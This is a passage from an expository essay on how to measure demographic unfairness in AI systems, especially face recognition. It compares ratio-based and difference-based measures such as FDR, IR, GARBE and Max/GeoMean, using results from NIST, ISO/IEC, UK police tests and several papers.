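where m is a group's accuracy and n its size. The lower end is the level the group very probably reaches, and the upper end is the highest level the data can't rule out. For A's worst-served group these are 98.5% and 99.5%, and for B's 61.5% and 66.5%, so a near-zero error rate in the best-served group no longer distorts the comparison. The formula still fails at zero errors. For five people and no errors it gives 100% at both ends, while an exact calculation supports only about 55% as the lower end.

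In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of favourable decisions with everyone else's. They use a standard large-sample test if every count in the comparison is at least 30, and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior if any count is smaller. At the 0.1% error rate of A's best-served group, it would take about 30,000 cases to reach 30 errors.

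They also calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If the system turns down 30% of people overall, a group of ten must have at least six rejections before the test can call it disadvantaged. If it turns down 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected. Below that size, the test cannot find evidence of discrimination, so a finding of "no significant disparity" gives no information about fairness.

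*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reduces these intervals to a single score. Its "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval for the difference, or zero if the interval includes zero. It also explains why simple tests go wrong near zero. When a small group's rate approaches 0% or 100%, the estimated variance shrinks toward zero and the test statistic grows without bound, so a few tiny groups can dominate the result.

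By the simple interval for the difference, system A's excess is 0.25 points with 1,000 cases per group. With the same rates, it would be 0.70 with 10,000 cases and zero with 500, so a developer could improve this score by testing fewer people, without changing the system. Himmelreich and colleagues warn about that incentive for the more lenient version of their own test, although it didn't appear in their experiments, where more data also made the models better. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues keep sampling uncertainty out of their bias measure. That seems the better principle for reporting, with the interval printed next to the estimate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) pools information across groups, which can also make the estimates more stable.

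*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that testers who ignore the uncertainty flag random fluctuations in small groups and overlook small but real gaps in large ones. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, found that smaller samples could produce false alarms when a model was fair, and could even point to bias against the wrong group when the real gap was small.

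Numerical settings, such as the precision of the calculations, can change a borderline result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different settings and checked whether the gap between groups still passed a limit of 0.05. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit, 6 changed. None of the 43 verdicts whose interval excluded it changed. The verdicts share records, so these are not 60 independent checks, and most of the contrast comes from the simpler models trained on tables of data.

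## Ratios in tests of face recognition

Face recognition developers deliberately hold one of their systems' two error rates close to zero, whereas in most fields a group has almost no errors only by chance. Any ratio between groups' values of that rate therefore has a tiny denominator. Testers have been arguing since about 2020 over how to summarise the gaps between groups.

### Two error rates on very different scales

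A face recognition system turns each photo into a set of numbers and calculates a similarity score for any two photos. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports a match. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly reports as matches. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but raises the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects.

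Howard, Laird and colleagues write in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) that developers almost always choose a threshold that makes false matches far rarer than false non-matches. Database searches are one reason. If police compare one photo with a million others, a false match rate of 1% produces about 10,000 wrong candidates, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition, sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 1 or 3 in 100,000 for the tables in its *FRTE Demographics*.

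Everyone faces the same threshold, but scores run higher for some groups than for others, so a group's own false match rate can be far from the overall one. Howard and colleagues give the range across eight groups for one algorithm:

| Error rate | Lowest group | Highest group | Difference, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 0.001% | about 0.05% | 0.049 | 50 |
| False non-match | 1.29% | 6.54% | 5.25 | 5.1 |

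The gap in false non-matches is about a hundred times the gap in false matches when measured as a difference, but the gap in false matches is ten times as large when measured as a ratio. A tester who wants a single fairness score for this algorithm has to decide whether the formula should use differences or ratios.

The two gaps also tend to have different causes. NIST attributes many false non-matches to poor photos, such as under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people or pictures taken with a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short traveller. Gaps in false matches appear even with excellent photos, and NIST says they can result from having too few images of a group in the training data.

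### Three summary measures

Three research groups proposed formulas that combine the gap in false matches with the gap in false non-matches. Each formula weights false matches by α, a number between 0 and 1, and false non-matches by 1 − α.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) came from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, in 2020. It uses differences:

FDR = 1 − [α × D₁ + (1 − α) × D₂],

where D₁ is the highest group false match rate minus the lowest, and D₂ is the same for false non-match rates, both as fractions. A score of 1 means equality and 0 is the worst possible.

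The Inequity Rate (IR), which NIST scientists proposed in 2021, uses max-to-min ratios:

IR = R₁^α × R₂^(1 − α),

where R₁ is the ratio for false matches and R₂ the ratio for false non-matches. Like the ratios it combines, it is 1 at equality and has no upper limit.

Howard and colleagues, most of whom worked at a US government-funded test laboratory in Maryland, added the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of spread that economists apply to incomes. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the version they chose is

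G = [n/(n − 1)] × [sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j] / (2n²x̄),

and the score is

GARBE = α × G₁ + (1 − α) × G₂,

with G₁ for false matches and G₂ for false non-matches. Zero means equality, and 1 means that a single group has all the errors.

With α = 0.5, the algorithm in the table has an FDR of about 0.974, which looks almost perfect, but an IR of about 16, which looks terrible. If the worst group's false match rate rose tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, the FDR would fall only to 0.971, while the IR would rise to 50.

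### The audit of 126 algorithms

Howard and colleagues tested the three formulas on real error rates from the annex of a 2019 NIST report. The annex showed results for 126 algorithms and eight groups defined by race and sex, but only as charts, so they copied the numbers by hand. The photos were American police mugshots, and each algorithm's threshold gave one of the groups a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

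More than 95% of the FDR scores fell between 0.9 and 1. False match rates are so small that their differences hardly affect the score, so it was roughly 1 minus half the gap in false non-match rates. Raising α, the weight on false matches, doesn't help much. For the typical algorithm, false matches contributed as much as false non-matches only when α was 0.99 or more. A buyer who set α to 0.9 to make false matches the main concern would still be choosing mostly by false non-matches.

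The IR didn't have this problem, because ratios put both error rates on similar scales. At α = 0.5 the scores ranged from 2.4 to 26.4, and the highest score in the audit was 63.1. But the IR has no upper limit, so another algorithm could score 6,000, and a score of 20 has no fixed meaning. Howard and colleagues note that a buyer could pick algorithms from the best quarter of the scores, but the cutoff would change from one study to the next. The IR also can't be calculated if any group has zero errors, which becomes more likely as testers split people into smaller groups.

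GARBE scores ran from 0.165 to 0.618 at α = 0.5, about half the available range. Howard and colleagues judged the three formulas by three criteria:

| Criterion | FDR | IR | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps affect the score in an intuitive way, at ordinary weights and realistic error rates | No | Yes | Yes |
| The scale has recognisable reference points, such as a minimum and a maximum | Yes | No | Yes |
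| The score exists even if a group has no errors | Yes | No | Yes |

They designed both the criteria and the only measure that meets all of them, so the clean sweep isn't strong evidence for GARBE. None of the criteria requires stability when error rates are near zero, which Ivrissimtzis and colleagues demand of any bias measure, and GARBE doesn't have it. With two groups, the Gini coefficient simplifies to

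G = (w − b)/(w + b) = (R − 1)/(R + 1),

so it depends only on the max-to-min ratio. System A scores 0.82, C 0.33 and B 0.09, and A again looks the least fair by a wide margin. If one of two groups has no errors, G is 1 whether the other group's error rate is 50% or 0.001%. The third criterion guarantees that a number comes out, but that number may be no more useful than an infinite ratio. (If no group has any errors, the formula divides zero by zero, and even GARBE fails.)

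Howard and colleagues point out that testers could manipulate the Gini coefficient by merging groups. In their example, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors give a score of 0.25. Merging the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each, and a perfect score of 0. The example uses error counts. With error rates, the tester would need a different merger, because merging two groups averages their rates. Rates of 0%, 5% and 10% give 0.67, but merging the first and last groups, if they are the same size, leaves two rates of 5% and a score of 0. Howard and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a Gini score also state the groups and their sizes.

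### Plotting accuracy against fairness

A system that rejects every pair of photos is useless, but its FDR is a perfect 1 because every group has a false match rate of 0% and a false non-match rate of 100%. (The IR and GARBE are undefined here because the false match part of each divides zero by zero.) To account for accuracy as well as fairness, Howard and colleagues plotted each algorithm's overall false non-match rate against its GARBE score and kept only the Pareto-efficient ones, meaning that no other algorithm was both more accurate and fairer.

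This cut the list from 126 algorithms to nine, six of which had an overall false non-match rate below 1%. At one end was an algorithm from DiDi, with a false non-match rate of about 0.22% and a GARBE score of about 0.54, and at the other was one from Intellifusion, with a rate of about 0.38% and a score of about 0.37. Howard and colleagues leave it to the system's designers to decide whether a GARBE score 0.17 lower, and so fairer, is worth about 16 more failures per 10,000 attempts.

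The plot is better than a single score, but it can fail to rule out a bad system. If the two groups are the same size, systems A, C and B have overall error rates of 0.55%, 6% and 33%, and Gini scores of 0.82, 0.33 and 0.09. Each is less accurate than the one before but scores as fairer, so all three are Pareto-efficient, even though B is worse for both groups than either A or C. The 1% limit on overall errors is more useful here than the fairness axis because it removes both B and C.

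### NIST and the choice of denominator

NIST dropped its own ratio soon after proposing it. In July 2022 it published a draft of Interagency Report 8429, on how to summarise demographic gaps. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST considers in the draft how to avoid making an algorithm look bad because it has almost no errors for one group and slightly more for another, when a rival is less accurate for both. Systems A and B differ in this way.

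*Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes several repairs that NIST considered. NIST could change the threshold, which would raise the false match rates and so the denominators. It could add a fixed constant to the denominator, like the floor that Than proposes for ratios in general. Or it could divide the highest group's rate by the arithmetic or geometric mean of all the groups' rates, instead of by the lowest rate. The geometric mean of K rates is the K-th root of their product. NIST's leading candidate was the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, or Max/GeoMean.

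Its advantage is that one group with almost no errors affects it much less. If the lowest group's rate falls to a tenth, the max-to-min ratio rises tenfold. With eight groups, Max/GeoMean rises only by a factor of the eighth root of 10, or 1.33. It can also separate two situations that the max-to-min ratio treats as equal. Suppose seven groups have a false match rate of 0.05% and one has 0.001%, or the reverse:

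| Eight groups | Max-to-min ratio | Max/GeoMean |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually well served (0.001%), seven at 0.05% | 50 | 1.6 |
| One unusually badly served (0.05%), seven at 0.001% | 50 | 31 |

Most people would be more worried by the second row, and Max/GeoMean agrees with them.

With only two groups the repair doesn't change anything important. Max/GeoMean is then the square root of the max-to-min ratio, and dividing by the arithmetic mean gives 2R/(R + 1). These are the scores for the running examples:

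| System | Error rates | Max-to-min | Max over arithmetic mean | Max/GeoMean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% and 1.0% | 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 0.82 |
| B | 30% and 36% | 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| C | 4% and 8% | 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.33 |

The values are less extreme, but the ranking is the same in every column. System B still ranks as the fairest, even though it fails at least 30% of the people in each group. Max/GeoMean therefore solves the problem of a single outlying group but not the problem the draft report raised, at least when comparing two groups.

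The geometric mean also fails when any group has no errors, because one zero makes the whole product zero. The arithmetic mean stays above zero as long as at least one group has errors. The highest rate divided by the arithmetic mean also can't exceed the number of groups, so it has the fixed scale that Howard and colleagues wanted. Kotwal and Marcel prefer the geometric mean because error rates can range over several orders of magnitude, and an arithmetic mean would mostly reflect the few groups with the highest rates.

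Biometric Update reports that in the 2022 results almost every algorithm had a Max/GeoMean between 1 and 2 for false non-matches. For false matches, the values ranged from just over 6 to over 300. Corsight AI, a vendor, claimed leadership in reducing bias with scores of 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches. The group with its highest false match rate therefore had about 20 times the typical group's rate. Without the rates, a reader can't tell whether that group's rate was 20 in a million or 20 in a thousand.

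NIST's present table does include the rates. NIST last updated it on March 5, 2025. For false matches, it compares pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with five regions, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 groups. Each algorithm has these columns:

- its overall false non-match rate, so that readers can look at the accurate algorithms first;
- the lowest and the highest group false match rate;
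- the highest rate over the lowest, over the arithmetic mean and over the geometric mean;
- the average distance of the groups from the geometric mean, on a logarithmic scale;
- the Gini coefficient;
- five ratios between particular groups, such as East Africa over East Europe, women over men, and people over 65 over people aged 20 to 35.

The table for false non-matches is similar but compares only regions of birth. It covers comparisons of ordinary airport immigration photos with good portraits. Neither table lists the difference between the highest and lowest rates, though readers can calculate it. Showing both rates next to the ratios seems more important than which ratio NIST prefers, because readers can then see when an alarming ratio comes from a rate of a few in a million.

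NIST's latest one-to-one tests, in September 2026, brought new leaders, but demographic disparities persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

### The international standard

The international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (ISO/IEC 19795-10), published in October 2024, gives methods for comparing error rates across groups. For two groups, testers can calculate a difference or a ratio. For more than two, they can divide the largest error rate by the geometric mean of the rates or use the Gini coefficient. Its examples give both two-group measures, so false non-match rates of 5% and 25% differ by 20 percentage points and by a factor of 5.

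*Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) said that the working draft of the standard had deprecated aggregate measures, which combine false matches and false non-matches in one score. It also listed the treatment of 0% error rates under the geometric mean as an open question. The published standard has an annex on aggregate measures, but the annex is informative, so a test can conform without following it.

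Kotwal and Marcel rightly warn that the weights in a combined score are often subjective, and that error rates on different scales can skew the result towards one kind of error, as happened with the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR). A border agency and a phone maker would also want different weights. On a phone, a false match lets an impostor in, while a false non-match mostly annoys the owner.

ISO/IEC leaves regulators and buyers to decide how much disparity is acceptable. It requires testers to write down beforehand which groups and measures they will compare, how large a gap they want to detect, and how many samples they need. This would have prevented some of the arguments above, because a tester who must name the size of gap that matters has to consider whether to express it in percentage points or as a ratio.

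Regulators could also compare every group with a target rate instead of with the best-served group. Kotwal and Marcel describe one such measure, the mean absolute percentage error, which averages each group's distance from a chosen false match rate as a percentage of that rate. The denominator is the chosen rate, so it doesn't approach zero when one group has almost no false matches. Oddly, the measure counts a group with no false matches as 100% off target, while a group above the target can be thousands of percent off.

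The testing company Fime and its academic partners concluded that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition, according to Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026).

### Four measures on one set of models

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, March 2026) shows what happens to these measures as false matches become rarer. The researchers tested nine multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. They gave each model pairs of face photos and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person. They applied thresholds to the answers, as with any face recognition system. They dropped one model because it only ever gave two different answers.

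They compared false match rates across four ethnic groups using the difference, the max-to-min ratio, Max/GeoMean and the Gini coefficient. Here are the results for FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model and the only one with special training on faces, on a standard collection of photos and video called IJB-C:

| Overall false match rate | Difference, points | Max-to-min ratio | Max/GeoMean | Gini |
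|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.099 |
| About 5% | 2.0 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 4.91 | 2.16 | 0.311 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.387 |

Only the threshold changes between the rows. From top to bottom, the difference shrinks to a twentieth of its first value, while the ratio goes from mild to infinite. Max/GeoMean rises more slowly but breaks down at the same threshold. At the strictest threshold, the ratio was infinite for all five models that could reach that threshold, although the largest difference between any two ethnic groups was 0.2 points. Öztürk and colleagues warn that the ratio is unstable when the lowest rate approaches zero, and that ratio-based measures become uninterpretable for many models at strict thresholds.

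Small samples account for much of this. Each of the three smaller ethnic groups had only about 700 to 800 pairs in which both people belonged to the group. Even if half of those pairs showed different people, a group with 350 such pairs and a true false match rate of 0.1% would have a 70% chance of showing no false matches. With three such groups, an infinite ratio was close to guaranteed, whether or not the models were fair. The 0.1% threshold is also a hundred times looser than 1 in 100,000. A tester would need a million different-person pairs from each group to expect even ten false matches at the stricter rate.

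The Gini coefficient stays finite, but Öztürk and colleagues used a different scale from Howard and colleagues because they left out the factor n/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups. Their version can't exceed 0.75 with four groups or 0.5 with two, although they describe a scale that approaches 1. Two models scored exactly 0.75 at the strictest threshold on IJB-C, which means that one ethnic group had all the false matches. The difference for both was 0.1 points. A score of 0.75 is therefore the worst possible with four groups, not three-quarters of the way to it, and it can't be compared directly with a Gini coefficient from the 2022 audit.

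On a second, harder set of photos, the opposite error appeared, and a weak model looked fair. Ovis1.5, which did barely better than a coin toss, had a ratio of 1.10 and the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.020. FaceLLM-8B, again the most accurate, had a ratio of 4.76. Switching from ratios to differences wouldn't have helped, because the difference was 47.8 points for FaceLLM-8B and 7.3 points for Ovis1.5. Öztürk and colleagues say that weak models look fair because they make similar numbers of mistakes for everyone. They don't think accuracy and fairness must conflict, since FaceLLM-8B had almost no gap between women and men on IJB-C, at a threshold where its ratio was 1.02.

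### The dispute over the 2019 results

The practical argument about ratios began with NIST's first demographic study in December 2019. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people and found that false match rates differed between groups by large factors. For photos of people from East Africa, some one-to-one algorithms had up to 100 times the baseline rate.

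Industry groups and their allies replied that the factors were large because the rates were small. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in January 2020 that low error rates can make small gaps look large. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* also stressed that some of the most accurate search algorithms had gaps in false positives too small to detect, and that most algorithms had lower false-negative rates for Black men than for white men. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reported that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group on the mugshot photos. One of NIST's examples had a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, 2.5 and 10 times the rate for white men.

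The false match rate for white men was 0.01%, so a rate 10 times as high adds 9 false matches per 10,000 comparisons. That difference is small only if the system makes few comparisons. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but searching a police database takes one for every photo in it. In a database of 19 million photos, rates of 0.01% and 0.1% would produce 1,900 and 19,000 wrong candidates per search. Real searches use stricter thresholds, and NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) warns that this multiplication doesn't apply to some search algorithms because they don't work as a series of separate comparisons. It also says that a group whose members police search for more often will have more false positives.

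ITIF's other points are weaker. Lower false-negative rates for Black men don't offset higher false match rates, because the two errors harm different people in different ways. Whether a gap is "undetectable" depends on the sample as well as the algorithm. But the claim that the best search algorithms had much smaller gaps matters, because it means large gaps are not inevitable.

### The UK police test

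The UK has since tested a system that police use, so the low-error-rate argument can be checked directly. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report to the Home Office, evaluated the accuracy and equitability of the search software, which came from Cognitec.

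The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives the report's false positive identification rates, which are the shares of searches for people who aren't in the database that return somebody anyway:

| Group | False positive rate | Per 10,000 searches | Ratio to white | Difference from white, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
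| Black men | 0.4% | 40 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 | 100 | 3.96 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 | 138 | 5.46 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 | 248 | 9.86 |

The ratios are suspect because the best-served group's rate is near zero. Rounding alone makes them uncertain, since a published 0.04% could be anything from 0.035% to 0.045%, which puts the ratio for Black people between about 122 and 157. Rounding hardly changes the difference between the rates, which is also large. About one search in ten for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a false candidate. ITIF's argument fails for Black women, Asian people and Black people as a whole, because the gap is large in absolute terms. It has some force only for Black men, whose rate is ten times the white rate but still 0.4%.

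Other summary numbers would have made this result look harmless. If we count the searches that correctly return nobody, the success ratio for Black women against white people is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Max/GeoMean for the white, Asian and Black rates is 5.7, lower than any false match score in NIST's 2022 results. Those results came from a different test with many more groups, so the comparison doesn't show which software is better, but a reader who saw only the 5.7 could easily mistake it for a good result.

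The Home Office described the finding more mildly. In its summary, it said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, and that the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. The summary gives no rates by group. The Home Office also said that trained staff check every candidate and that police treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. Those checks reduce the harm from a false candidate, but staff still have far more false candidates to reject when the photo shows a Black woman than when it shows a white person.

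Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current one was 5.9, and Cognitec says that its updates have greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

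The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The laboratory tested that too, and a second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the replacement has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation". That would support ITIF's view that the best algorithms have largely closed the gap. However, the second summary gives no group rates either, and whether a gap counts as significant depends on how many searches the laboratory ran for each group.

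## When a ratio is the better measure

When errors are rare, the difference between two groups' error rates is always small, and a tester who looks only at the difference may dismiss a gap that matters. For example, a rule that allows a gap of up to 5 points will pass every system whose worst-served group has an error rate below 5%, even if that group has all the errors.

### The case for preferring ratios

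Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for ratios in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. Five teams had used differences to train their models in papers for FAccT, a conference on algorithmic fairness. When Yeh and colleagues asked why, all five said it was only because earlier papers had done so.

The main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its false positive rate is 2% for Black people and 1% for white people. The difference of one percentage point might look fair, but among people who would not reoffend, a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to be labeled high-risk.

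The ratio measure that Yeh and colleagues use is one minus the lower rate over the higher. For error rates this equals

(w − b)/w = d/w,

the relative gap over the worst-served group's rate. It is 0.5 in the example. Because w can't exceed 1, dividing d by it can't make the result smaller, so the ratio measure is always at least as large as the difference. This is their first theorem. Any system that keeps the ratio measure below 0.2 therefore also keeps the difference below 0.2, but the reverse isn't true. A system with a difference of 0.01 can have a ratio measure anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

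Their second theorem gives a more exact range. If both groups' rates lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and the difference between them is d, the ratio measure lies between d/U and d/(L + d). Suppose the difference is 5 points. If the rates can be anywhere from 1% to 41%, the ratio measure lies between 0.12 and 0.83. If they can be anywhere from 55% to 95%, it lies between 0.05 and 0.08. Knowing the difference is therefore almost enough to determine the ratio measure, unless the rates may be near zero.

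Yeh and colleagues then checked how wide the range is on real data. They used COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, to compare African-American and Caucasian people, and LIAR, a set of political statements labelled true or false, to compare Democrats and Republicans. For each setting, they drew 1.5 million logistic regression models (simple classifiers) with random weights and plotted the ratio measure against the difference. The points fell almost on a line for accuracy but covered a large area for false positive and false negative rates.

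They also removed race or party, and features closely tied to it, from the models' inputs. The differences in false positive and false negative rates became small, but the ratio measure still ranged from 0 to 1. A developer can therefore meet a limit on the difference without doing anything to make the model fair. This seems to me their strongest finding, although it shows only what is possible, since the models were random and nobody would deploy most of them.

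They also trained models in two ways. The first added an unfairness penalty to the usual training objective, with 100 weights and 100 random starts for each. Models penalised for the difference and models penalised for the ratio fell on nearly the same line, because the ratio penalty is the difference penalty divided by the higher rate.

The second way used a Seldonian algorithm, which aims to guarantee with high confidence that the finished model stays within a chosen limit. They tried six limits from 0.2 down to 0.025, with 1,000 runs each. When they limited the difference in false negative rates on COMPAS, the models' ratios varied widely. Limiting the ratio kept the models on a straight line. For false positives, the ratio-limited models lay below the others on the plot. Yeh and colleagues took this as confirmation that limiting the ratio also shrinks the difference. But the ratio measure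 is d/w, so when two models have the same difference, the lower one on the plot must have a higher error rate for its worst-served group.

They conclude that researchers should prefer ratios unless the application gives a reason not to, such as a law that limits the difference.

### Why a stricter measure can pick the worse system

The first theorem shows that the ratio measure is stricter when both measures have the same numerical limit. It doesn't show that the stricter measure rejects the more harmful systems. With a limit of 0.2 on each, the running examples come out like this:

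| System | Error rates | Difference | Ratio measure | Passes on difference | Passes on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% and 1.0% | 0.009 | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| B | 30% and 36% | 0.06 | 0.17 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 4% and 8% | 0.04 | 0.50 | Yes | No |

Only B meets the ratio limit, although it is the worst system for both groups. There is also no reason to give the two measures the same limit. If a tester allowed a difference of only 0.05, B would fail the difference limit while still meeting the ratio limit.

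The ratio measure used by Yeh and colleagues also can't exceed 1, so the example of 2% against 1% doesn't show how the max-to-min ratio behaves nearer zero. Halving the error rate of system A's best-served group doubles the max-to-min ratio but raises their measure only from 0.90 to 0.95. The ranking of systems stays the same.

Yeh and colleagues studied only two groups at a time, and they left open which approach needs less data and which copes better with noisy training data. Noise in the test data also matters, in addition to the sampling error that already makes ratios of rare errors so uncertain. *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (Poole, 2010) gives a medical example with the same rates of 2% and 1%. If doctors wrongly diagnose a disease in 2% of the people who don't have it, the measured rates become 3.96% and 2.98%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.3, while the difference falls only from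 1 percentage point to 0.98.

Mistakes in a fairness test's answer key would have the same effect. If the key wrongly counts 2% of correct results as errors in both groups, system A's measured error rates become about 2.1% and 3.0%. The ratio drops from 10 to 1.4, while the difference drops only from 0.90 to 0.88 percentage points. A tester who relied on the ratio would greatly underestimate the disparity.

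### Rare harms and the price of a guarantee

Than correctly argues in *No-Free-Fairness* (June 2026) that differences give too little weight to gaps in rare harms. Error rates of 51% and 50% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 2% and 1%, but the ratios are 1.02 and 2. Than is also right that limiting the difference doesn't limit the ratio, because the best-served group's rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

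Than also appeals to regulation and epidemiology, but these arguments are less convincing. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so controlling the ratio of error rates doesn't ensure compliance with it. Epidemiologists use ratios as a standard measure, but Poole disputes the reasons they traditionally give.

The paper's theorems are about what fairness costs. The first covers tasks where even the best possible system makes errors for some group. If that group is the worst-served one and w* is the lowest error rate that any system could reach for it, then

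overall error rate ≥ (b/w) × w*.

Suppose a tenth of system A's users belong to the worst-served group, and no system could get that group's error rate below 1.0%. The overall rate is now 0.19%. If the developer allows a ratio of at most 2, the best-served group's rate has to rise to at least 0.5%, and the overall rate to 0.55%. Equal rates would require an overall rate of at least 1.0%, more than five times the present figure. Meeting either target requires levelling down. Requiring a difference of zero would have the same effect as requiring a ratio of 1, since both mean equal rates. Than proves a matching result for cases where the type of model, rather than the task, limits how low the error rate can go.

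The second theorem assumes clean data and the existence of a perfect rule. Than proves that for any learning method and any number of training examples, there is some problem on which the expected ratio between two groups' error rates is at least 1/4, where the denominator has a floor, c, to keep it away from zero. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which is above 1/4, so the theorem doesn't rule out equality or support Than's conclusion that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable. For example, a system that decided every case by tossing a coin would have an error rate of 50% for both groups on every problem, and a ratio of exactly 1 with any floor up to 50%.

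The most striking claim is that strict relative fairness may require exponentially many training examples. It rests on a bound for the worst-case overall error rate, which is at least

c × (1 − p)/4,

where p is the share of people in the group whose rate is in the denominator. If c shrinks only slowly as the number of examples grows, this bound shrinks slowly too, and Than treats that as the price of controlling the ratio. But c is part of the scoring formula and puts no restriction on the learner. The bound holds for every c up to 1, whether or not anyone tries to keep the ratio low. With c = 1 and p = 0.1 it gives a worst-case error rate of at least 22.5%, however many examples the learner has. The bound reflects the fact that some problems are too irregular to learn from a sample, and it doesn't establish an extra cost for guaranteeing a ratio.

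### A million people in each group

Suppose a million people in each group use system A once, and it makes 1,000 errors in the best-served group and 10,000 in the worst-served. The worst-served group has ten of every eleven errors, and 9,000 more than it would have at the best-served group's error rate. Neither fact makes the other less important. With 1,000 people per group, the ratio and difference between the error rates would be the same, but there would be only nine extra errors.

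Neither measure accounts for how severe an error is. An extra 9,000 wrongful arrests would be a scandal, while an extra 9,000 failed phone unlocks could be a minor nuisance.

Repeated use also changes the picture. The next table gives the chance that system A wrongs a person at least once, if each use is independent of the others:

| Uses per person | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Ratio | Difference, points |
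|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 6.7 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Almost 100% | 1.6 | 36.8 |

If errors are independent, a gap of 0.9 percentage points per use becomes a gap of 54 points in the share of people wronged at least once after 100 uses. A tester who saw only the per-use gap would probably underestimate the later one, and the ratio of 10 would have been a better warning. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same people repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each of them more often. System B would do far worse, wronging at least 97% of each group within ten uses if errors are independent.

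Ratios may also carry over better from one setting to another. In medicine, relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*. A doctor can then apply a ratio from a trial to a patient whose risk is higher or lower than the trial average. A tester could do the same with a ratio measured in a laboratory if worse conditions multiplied every group's error rate by the same factor. Worse conditions don't always do this, as the speech recognition tests with blanked-out audio showed.

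### Which question each measure answers

Health researchers disagreed about whether to use ratios or differences before fairness researchers did. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compares prostate cancer deaths among Black and white men in the United States between 1990 and 2005. The death rate fell by 30.8% for Black men and by 36.4% for white men. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38, while the difference between them fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000. Researchers who reported only the ratio concluded that inequality had grown.

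Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, the obesity rate among American men rose from 13.8% to 24.1% for those with little education and from 8.6% to 17.1% for those with more. The ratio between the two rates fell from 1.60 to 1.41, but the difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

No calculation can settle whether inequality grew in these cases, because the two measures rest on different ideas of what it means for inequality to stay the same. *When the technical is also normative*, a paper on health indices, explains that inequality is unchanged by a relative measure if everyone's figure changes by the same percentage, and by an absolute measure if everyone's figure changes by the same amount. Doubling both of system A's error rates, to 0.2% and 2.0%, leaves the ratio at 10, while adding ten percentage points to both, to 10.1% and 11.0%, leaves the difference at 0.9 percentage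 points. People can reasonably disagree about which change leaves the groups as unequal as before.

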